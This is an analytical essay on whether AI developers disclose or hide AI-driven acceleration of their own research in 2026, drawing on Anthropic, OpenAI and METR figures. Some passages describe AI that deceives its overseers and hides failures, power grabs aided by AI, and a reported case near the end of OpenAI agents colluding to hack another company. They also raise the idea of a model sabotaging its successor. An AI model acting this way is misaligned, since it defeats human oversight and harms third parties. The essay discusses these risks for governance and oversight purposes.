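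If companies with strong acceleration hide it and weaker ones boast, an announcement can become evidence against the claim. In the earlier example, 6 of the 30 companies with strong acceleration speak, and so do 21 of the other 70. If all 21 falsely claim strong acceleration, only 6 of the 27 claims are true, or 22%, which is lower than the 30% an outsider would have guessed without any announcement. If only 3 of the 21 exaggerate, two thirds of the claims are true. Outside checks matter because without them outsiders can't tell honest claims from exaggerated ones.

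The table compares the motives. The last column lists observations that would favour one motive over the others, though none of them is proof.

| Motive | What the company hides | From whom | Error outsiders make | What would point to this motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | How large its speed-up is and which tasks it comes from | Rivals, and therefore the public | They underestimate acceleration, but officials may have the right figure | The company gives regulators full figures in private and asks for confidentiality |
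| Fear of state takeover | How large its speed-up is and how little people supervise the work | Officials and voters | They underestimate acceleration and overestimate human control | It resists confidential checks as well as public ones, or reports figures just under a threshold |
| Discouraging rivals | How small its lead is | Rivals | They overestimate the lead | Its claims outrun what its later models can do, and it refuses checks by third parties |
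| Raising money | How much of the work still depends on people | Investors | They overestimate acceleration | Its claims grow before it sells shares, and are weaker in documents that create legal liability |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and they may partly cancel out. If fear of a race leads it to halve the figure it publishes and the need for money leads it to double that figure, outsiders could end up with the right number by accident.

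### Pretext

A company that wants a pretext for holding back a model can cite preventing misuse, which the public usually accepts as a good reason. Avoiding a race is also respectable, but protecting a lead sounds selfish, and avoiding government control sounds worse. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers explained why companies would keep research-capable models internal by pointing to competitive advantage in 12 cases and to security or the spread of dangerous capabilities in 6. These answers show what researchers expect, not what companies think. But if the researchers are right, competitive advantage is the more common reason, and companies would find it harder to admit.

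Outsiders can rarely detect a pretext because a company that really had the stated motive would say the same thing. Suppose 100 companies each hold back a model, 60 to prevent misuse and 40 to protect a lead. All 60 say they are preventing misuse, and so do 36 of the 40. Of the 96 companies that give this explanation, 60 are telling the truth, or about 63%. An outsider would have guessed 60% before hearing any explanation, so hearing it barely changes the estimate.

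Outsiders can learn more from actions that a company with the hidden motive has more reason to avoid. Suppose they ask the companies to let an independent evaluator confirm the danger and see how widely staff use the model. If 50 of the 60 honest companies agree and only 10 of the other 40 do, agreement raises the estimated chance that a company is honest from 60% to 83%. A company protecting a research lead has reason to refuse because the check would reveal heavy internal use. The check works less well on a company that fears its rivals and trusts the evaluator to keep quiet, because that company has little reason to refuse.

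The respectable reason for withholding a model, that it is dangerous, may also be true, as it is for OpenBrain's Agent-2. To show that danger wasn't the deciding reason, an outsider would need to know whether the company would have released a harmless model. Internal emails might show this, but even staff may not know, particularly if different executives supported the same decision for different reasons.

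Race avoidance can be a pretext. A company that withholds its figures from a regulator might say it fears leaks to China or to competitors. The regulator could test this by offering to view the figures on the company's premises without taking copies. A company worried only about leaks would find this easier to accept than one that didn't want officials to see them.

### Traces that are hard to hide

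Outsiders don't have to rely on what companies say. A large research effort uses chips, staff and money, and some of this is visible.

Computing power is probably the hardest to hide and among the hardest to interpret. Suppose outsiders know that a company owns a million AI chips and estimate that its customers use between 400,000 and 700,000 of them, leaving 300,000 to 600,000 for research. Even if they knew the exact number, they couldn't tell how many of those chips were running automated researchers and how many were training models or running experiments that people had designed. Chan and colleagues want governments to ask companies how they divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems that do research. They think substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

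Hiring is easy to follow through job advertisements and staff profiles, but hard to interpret. Some of Field and colleagues' participants suggested that people would recognise automated research when companies no longer needed researchers. That sign would come late, because companies might keep hiring as long as people could usefully direct AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands of people, so outsiders could then infer almost nothing from staff numbers about how much research was going on.

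The pace of releases is more closely related to progress, but the company controls it. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a company that released several newly trained large models close together would attract attention. To avoid this, it could keep improving one model after its main training run and release the results rarely or not at all. A burst of releases may also be a reaction to a competitor.

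Leaks are the most specific evidence, since an employee can describe what the models do and how much people supervise them. But leaks are irregular, and an outsider who hears a rumour has to work out whether it came from a leak or a boast.

Several weak traces together can be stronger evidence than any one of them. If an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has strong acceleration, then sees a trace that is twice as likely at a company that does, the estimate should rise to 46%. Three such traces would raise it to 77% if they were independent, but they usually aren't. A company that has just raised a lot of money will buy chips, hire people and release more products whether or not its research has sped up, and an outsider who counts these as three independent traces will be too confident.

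One researcher at a frontier company expected automation to be gradual and observable rather than sudden. If so, outsiders will have time to gather many small traces of it. They would have much less time if most of the speed-up came from a change in how a company uses chips it already owns.

### What released models leave out

Forecasters often measure AI progress by testing models that anyone can use. If companies always released models six months after finishing them, the measured trend would be six months out of date but have the correct slope. If the delay changed over time, the slope would be wrong too.

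Suppose a company normally releases a model three months after finishing it, but over the course of a year the delay grows to nine months. The model released at the start of the year was finished three months before the year began, and the one released at the end was finished three months into the year. Forecasters would see six months of work over twelve months and conclude that the rate of progress had halved.

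If the company's research also doubled in speed on the first day of that year, the six months of work between the two models would include three months at the old pace and three at double pace, equal to nine months of progress at the old pace. Forecasters would see nine months of progress in a year and report that the company had slowed by a quarter, although it had doubled its speed. They would discover the mistake only when the delay stopped growing. Both motives for silence could lengthen the delay in this way, because companies that want to hide acceleration have the most reason to hold models back when research is moving fastest.

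The released model may also be a weaker version of the one the company uses. Tests of the weaker model would reflect both how capable the company's best model is and how good the company is at shrinking its models. Two of Field and colleagues' participants thought a decision to keep models internal for a research advantage would be an important milestone. But that decision would also remove the data forecasters use to notice it.

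It isn't certain how common such decisions will be. In Field and colleagues' study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected more internal use, but of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would keep research-capable models internal, only half expected them to, and 20% expected public release. The team had invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who took part may have been more interested in the subject than most.

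Forecasters also need private data to predict what happens next. The speed of a self-reinforcing research process depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r, which measures whether better AI researchers produce improvements faster than new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems did all the research, progress would gradually fade if r were below 1 and keep accelerating if r were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

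The uncertainty is large, and better estimates would need a breakdown of spending that companies don't usually publish. A forecaster who sees only released models could therefore be wrong about both how fast research is moving now and whether the speed-up will continue.

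## What developers said about their own acceleration in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and Anthropic let an outside group inspect its internal data. This was more than would be expected from a developer trying to avoid a race or a state takeover. Both companies still withheld some information, and those omissions are better evidence of their motives than the published material.

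### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in staff productivity with the Mythos Preview model, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

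The company also gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

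Claude's results were less favorable on a test of research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

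In September, Anthropic added an index of the share of research that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety during one week in July.

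The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because Claude's work still needs checking.

### OpenAI's numbers

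OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's index. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

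Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI gave no overall multiplier. It wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as the individual measures.

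OpenAI also stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. As evidence, it reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. This is weak support, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than writing its code. A company might emphasise human control because it feared a state takeover or because the claim was accurate.

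Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". Willison (2026) joked that it was "RSI day" at OpenAI and noted that the company hadn't bothered to explain the abbreviation, which stands for recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI said it put tighter security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but other models used 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This matters for any attempt to slow research down, because an outsider who knew only about the restrictions might have thought that OpenAI had slowed sharply, when its researchers had mostly moved to other models.

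### Had Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

Anthropic's formal safety documents were more cautious than its June report. In the spring the company estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If staff were four times as productive, ten times that would speed up their work fortyfold, which the author thinks would far more than double progress. The author guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. So either the staff had overestimated their productivity, or Anthropic was closer to doubling its pace than it acknowledged.

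METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's February assessment of what its models could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Claude could easily replace entry-level researchers, but research could speed up a great deal before that happened. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but did not believe that AI had doubled the pace.

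On 5 November METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's capabilities were advancing. Anthropic had let it interview researchers and examine internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

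These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's August statement. If the pace doubled and AI caused only 60% of the increase, AI by itself would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, had been moving in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against that policy.

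### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down, and the published report also lacks some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's explanation. He wrote that the company shouldn't reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because this was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which he said would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

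This is the clearest statement of race avoidance by a developer in 2026, and it covers only part of what Anthropic knew. The company let METR publish the size of the speed-up but withheld its causes. Under the race-avoidance argument, a leader should do this when its rivals already suspect an acceleration. Anthropic also gave an outside evaluator much more information than it gave the public, as a company worried mainly about rivals might do.

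Still, a company that cared only about its profits would probably have made the same redactions, and McCandlish gave the commercial reason first. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether concern about the race would have been enough by itself. Readers also can't check METR's finding that no bottleneck seems likely to stop the acceleration, because the redactions hide the analysis behind it.

Well-informed people still learned something from the published figure. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Rival developers probably learned less because they had their own internal results.

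### Companies that published less

Google has described its use of AI in research only in general terms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes a statement that Google uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That description is compatible with almost any amount of acceleration. Chan and colleagues call the reporting of acceleration figures "incomplete and uneven", and the voluntary tracking they cite comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

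They don't claim to have surveyed every company, so their examples can't show that Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers published nothing. But none of the comparable figures here comes from those companies, and their motives are even harder to judge than Anthropic's. Meta took part in METR's joint risk assessment earlier in the year, so a company that says little in public may still accept outside checks.

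### Speaking in order to slow the race

Anthropic argued in its June report that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that kept going while the others paused could take the lead. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the report, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

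Anthropic starts from the same fear of a race as advocates of silence, but it recommends publishing. It argues that companies won't agree to slow down unless they believe that research is accelerating dangerously, and that they need a common measure of speed to tell whether the agreement is working. Anthropic's index was a step towards such a measure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company wants other labs to publish similar figures, though it admits that no standard method exists. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic has also suggested having third parties validate the figures.

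Dario Amodei made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Amodei wanted to slow progress without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. That condition limits what he can disclose. Evaluators can see a company's methods without passing them to competitors, but an international agreement would require China and American companies to trust each other's reports.

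Employees made a similar request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In his newsletter, Clark counted about 1,337 signatories, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Some signatories worked at companies that had published little about their own acceleration. But a signature commits only the employee and doesn't show how fast anyone's research is going.

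### How rivals responded

Globes reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call in Amodei's essay. There was some disagreement over method. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought companies could pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

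In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI published its argument the day before Anthropic's report, so it can't have been a reply.

None of these accounts describes a company speeding up because of a rival's disclosure. OpenAI's plans to automate research can't have been a response to these disclosures, because it had announced its research-intern goal the previous autumn, before any of them. Agents at OpenAI began doing more hours of work than people some time after the start of June, when Anthropic published its report. That timing could suggest a reaction, but OpenAI's use of agents had been growing all year.

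Such a response would also be hard to see, because a company that read Anthropic's report and moved more chips from customers to research wouldn't need to tell anyone why. The record of 2026 is therefore better evidence that disclosure didn't set off an obvious scramble than that it had no effect. The main response outsiders could see was more disclosure, although OpenAI may have been preparing its September figures for months and may not have been responding to Anthropic at all.

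### Publicity before a share sale

Critics suggested a commercial motive for Anthropic's candour. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the June report came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* interprets the report as a case for buying more computing power.

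If the aim was to raise money, the claims in a public report should be bolder than those in documents with more legal or regulatory weight, and to some extent they were. The June report gave figures of 8 times and 4 times, while the August risk report stated that research was not yet twice as fast. But the June figures measure output per person and the August one measures research progress. Anthropic also printed its doubts beside the larger numbers, and METR's later estimate suggests that the smaller number was not far off. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to include the test in which researchers who had chosen well beat its models about 80% of the time.

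The stronger complaint is that AI did much of the measuring. Claude judged whether coding sessions had succeeded and whether Claude models had chosen better next steps. Anthropic's index also relied on AI ratings, and OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded. If an AI judge tends to favour work that resembles its own, the scores could rise as more of the work comes from AI. Anthropic used the 127 strong human choices to check for bias, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk in its index. Staff polls are biased too, since METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

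### Naam's argument about level and rate

The writer Ramez Naam accepted that AI had become more capable in 2026 but denied that it was improving faster. The distinction matters because a single large jump can look like a lasting acceleration for a few months.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's analysis of its own models on an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimated acceleration depends on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, progress went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. The larger figure depends on a jump of roughly 8 points between two models released two months apart.

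If progress then returned to 15 points a year, the jump would have put Anthropic about 5.5 points ahead of the old trend, because two ordinary months would have brought 2.5 of the 8 points anyway. That lead, equal to a little over four months of ordinary progress, would stay the same size. If the rate had instead doubled to 30 points a year, the lead would grow by 15 points every year.

There were good reasons to suspect a one-time jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned in the spring that one strong result might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that nobody could sustain. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Naam used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though some converted scores may contain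 errors.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same point, so the doubling METR found came on top of that earlier acceleration.

METR's November report weakens Naam's case. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. He writes that this account no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's range still goes down to 1.3, so the true increase may be modest, and few outsiders can check the scores of models they can't use. But for months the best evidence on whether AI was accelerating was inside Anthropic, and Naam was arguing from public evidence.

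### How late the news came

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public learns of new capabilities three to nine months late. The table lists the 2026 cases where both the internal and public dates are at least roughly known.

| What outsiders learned | When it was true inside | When it became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | Release on 7 April | At least a week |
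| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research | August 2026 | 17 September | Two to seven weeks |
| Agents did more hours of work than people in OpenAI's research organisation | June 2026 or later | 6 September | Up to three months |
| Anthropic's models were improving faster after Opus 4.5 | From November 2025 | April 2026 at the earliest | At least four months |
| METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled | From October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | About a year |

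Most news about tools and working habits arrived faster than Kokotajlo guessed. News of the speed-up itself took longer, and METR's estimate came after his upper limit. Secrecy explains only part of that delay, because a month of data is too little to show a change in a yearly trend. The delay still matters to anyone who has to prepare, since at twice the old pace, hearing a year late means missing two years of ordinary progress.

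The gaps may also look short because the companies chose which dates to publish. Anthropic's charts mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, so the company evidently tracks the interval, but its text doesn't give the dates. The table also leaves out Model 2 and any other unreleased models for which the start of internal use is unclear, and these could have the longest gaps.

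### How well each motive fits

Anthropic withheld the causes of its speed-up partly so that others couldn't copy them, and published the size of the speed-up partly to persuade others to slow down. Race avoidance therefore led it to hide its methods, but not the acceleration itself. OpenAI's record shows this motive less clearly. It said it would balance transparency against security and proprietary information, which is ordinary trade-secret language, and didn't mention any worry that its figures would speed up rivals.

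Fear of state takeover fits the companies' behaviour less well. The government's June order against Anthropic's two newest models came eight days after *When AI builds itself* was published. The Council on Foreign Relations, writing soon after the order, considered the report arguably more important. Anthropic published more in September and then let METR publish an estimate higher than its own, whereas a company that mainly feared provoking officials might have gone quiet after the order. OpenAI wrote that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Staff of both companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also joined Chan and colleagues in asking governments to consider mandatory reporting.

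Anthropic and OpenAI probably did not hide their acceleration to keep the state away, since they asked the state to measure it. They could still fear nationalization, and may even hope that reporting rules will make it less likely. A developer that feared a takeover enough to stay silent would be among the companies that published no figures.

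## The costs of silence and disclosure to chosen audiences

Silence about acceleration mostly harms people outside the company. They can't check whether its systems are safe or who controls them, and they make laws, forecasts and agreements without knowing how fast research is moving.

### Too few people checking

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects the few dozen people checking a secret project's systems to report to a similarly small group of executives and officials, who would decide which worries to take seriously. They might have to judge whether an AI that behaves well is only pretending, or whether to spend time and money on a redesign that would make its reasoning easier to monitor. He compares them to the Manhattan Project physicists who feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and decided it was safe. He expects similar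 arguments about AI, with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that an AI system tries to hide from those it doesn't, which staff can find and fix as they go. But he thinks that once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single failure that it tries to hide could be catastrophic.

More reviewers make it more likely that someone will notice a hidden flaw. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting it, 30 reviewers working independently would have a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 would have a chance above 99%. Colleagues who share training, data and an employer tend to miss the same things, so outsiders with different methods would probably help more than extra staff.

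METR, an outside reviewer, drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but, unlike the company, thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Without that review, the public would have had only Anthropic's account.

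### Power without scrutiny

Kokotajlo's other main worry is that the systems will do exactly what a small group tells them, and that the group could use them to help it take over the US government. He also describes a more ordinary temptation, in which leaders who fear a trial over reckless decisions ask their AI systems how to avoid one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that ordinary checks might fail because companies, states and branches of government can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A group with secret access to a much stronger system could, for example, use it to persuade key decision-makers. Institutions can't prepare for this if they don't know the system exists.

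Telling only the president may make the problem worse. According to Kokotajlo, a president who didn't know about the project might shut it down if a whistleblower came forward. A president who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor, and could help discredit them. He would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak the secret. This would protect the company, but the public would lose one of its few ways of learning about the project.

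### Laws and forecasts based on old information

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, on 27 March 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about every 4.5 months. Over nine months, the requirement would fall to a quarter, so a model that needed 10^26 operations in March would need 2.5 × 10^25 by January. If AI had doubled that pace, the model would need about 6 × 10^24. The largest companies would probably still be covered, because they tend to use the computing power they save to build stronger models. But a smaller developer could match March's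 best models without being covered by the law. Legislators can allow for this only if they know how fast algorithms are improving.

Forecasters have the same difficulty, and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled surprised even METR's own team. Underestimating the pace means losing time to prepare. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves while people still have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. A government that expects three years to prepare but gets one can't make up the difference by writing rules faster.

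### Agreements that nobody can verify

Secrecy also makes it hard to agree on a slowdown. Suppose two companies promise to keep their progress multipliers at or below 2, and one of them secretly runs at 3. Over a year, it would gain an extra year of progress at the human-only rate. If outsiders could spot the breach within three months, the company would gain at most three extra months. A company that suspects its rival of planning to cheat has little reason to sign.

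Chan and colleagues recommend developing tools to verify such agreements. They also suggest that countries share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion, their term for years of AI progress happening in months or less. A government could hardly report those signs if its own companies hid them from it.

### Are the benefits of silence worth it?

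Silence does the most to prevent a race when one developer is far ahead and its rivals don't suspect it. But it also does the most harm then, because few people would be checking systems that change very quickly. The size of the lead therefore doesn't settle whether the developer should stay silent, and it helps to ask which information would do more good than harm if disclosed.

A company trying to avoid a race mainly needs to hide its methods and which tasks have sped up. Legislators, forecasters and parties to an agreement mostly need other facts, such as how large the speed-up is and how closely people supervise the work.

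In practice the two kinds of information overlap. Whether acceleration will continue depends on what might hold it back, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and information about these limits also helps rivals decide where to invest. That is partly why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said that the redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

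Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but he thinks the benefits outweigh this. His argument is strongest for safety cases, which give little help to anyone trying to build a similar system. It is weaker for evidence about bottlenecks, which would help even a rival that already knew about the speed-up.

Hiding research acceleration from the state is harder to defend, since many of the benefits go to the company. The public still has an interest in limiting what governments can do with the information. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite. Silence doesn't solve this problem, because a company and a president could reach a private deal with the same result, as OpenBrain and the White House do in *AI 2027*, and fewer people would be able to object.

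### Kokotajlo's proposals

Kokotajlo wants to make secret acceleration impossible without breaking a public promise or a rule. He offers these ideas tentatively:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret, if it is possible at all, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's models reached a set score on certain tests, it would keep a public record of its best internal results.
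- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, so that they could look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company would publish an up-to-date safety case and invite comments. Employees could criticise it online without asking for approval first.

A chief executive gives up little by pledging not to train in secret while nobody knows whether secret training is feasible, which is a reason to ask for the pledge early. A company that had already started would be much harder to persuade. But Anthropic has loosened a safety pledge to keep up with competitors, so a pledge without reporting rules may not last.

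Giving 10,000 researchers access would help safety checks the most, but it would also be the worst option for secrecy. A company might keep a secret among 200 people, but not among thousands of academics who want to publish, so rivals would soon know roughly how good the internal models were. The models would stay on the company's servers, so terrorists couldn't download them, but competitors might try to distill them.

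Kokotajlo also recommends the transparency measures that he and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed in a 2024 article for *Time*. They asked companies to tell the public when they first saw a major new capability in a model, and to publish their safety cases and the goals and behaviour they were training models to have. They also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers. Under these measures, the public would learn what a company had built without anyone outside gaining access to it.

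### Which audiences suit which motive

The table compares six ways of informing some people and not others.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the speed-up | Does it suit race avoidance? | Does it suit fear of state takeover? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government | Officials | Yes, unless they leak | No | No |
| Publication at a capability threshold | Everyone, once a model crosses it | Only before the threshold | Only before the threshold | Yes, if the company publishes enough detail |
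| Overall figures without methods | Everyone | Mostly | No | Barely |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators, then the public in part | Mostly | Partly | Only by trusting the evaluators |
| Joint disclosure by several companies | The public, for the group as a whole | Partly | Partly | Only by trusting whoever compiles it |
| Whistleblower protection | Whoever the law lets staff tell | No | No | Sometimes |

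A company worried only about rivals should find it easy to accept confidential reports to the government, but one that fears a state takeover has strong reason to resist them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports in a standard form, covering how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how the company decides to use a research system more widely. Officials would also learn about incidents involving internal models. To help officials understand the reports, the proposal includes public money for independent groups that can measure these things.

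If outsiders trust a company to announce when it crosses a threshold, they can take its silence to mean that it hasn't. But it is hard to decide when a model has crossed, because the thresholds in the companies' own safety policies, which Pistillo lists, are vague. Anthropic's version 2.2 referred to "dramatic acceleration", while Google's asked whether AI progress was "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This wording allows the kind of disagreement that METR had with Anthropic over its July models. The announcement would also come at the worst time for a company trying to avoid a race or a state takeover, just as the speed-up became large.

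Publishing only overall figures keeps methods private, but outsiders will find those figures hard to verify. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the numbers behind METR's headline result. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. If Anthropic had published only the poll, outsiders would have seen a precise figure that was several times too high.

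Joint disclosure makes it harder to single out one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drew on private information from all four, including trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included only the private information the companies approved for release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of release dates, so it can cover models that companies keep internal.

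Competitors can still learn from joint figures. Suppose four companies reveal that their average multiplier is 2. A company whose own multiplier is 1.2 can work out that the other three average almost 2.3, so it knows it is behind, but not which company to copy. Officials reading the same report would see an industry speeding up and have less reason to take over any one company. They might instead regulate all the companies, which a company worried about takeover would probably prefer.

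### Evaluators inside companies

The best-developed attempt to disclose to some audiences but not others places outside evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test cooperated to hack into the AI company Hugging Face. This happened well before the final version of the model, which is the one outside testers would normally see. A model could also sabotage the training of its successor while the company was using it internally.

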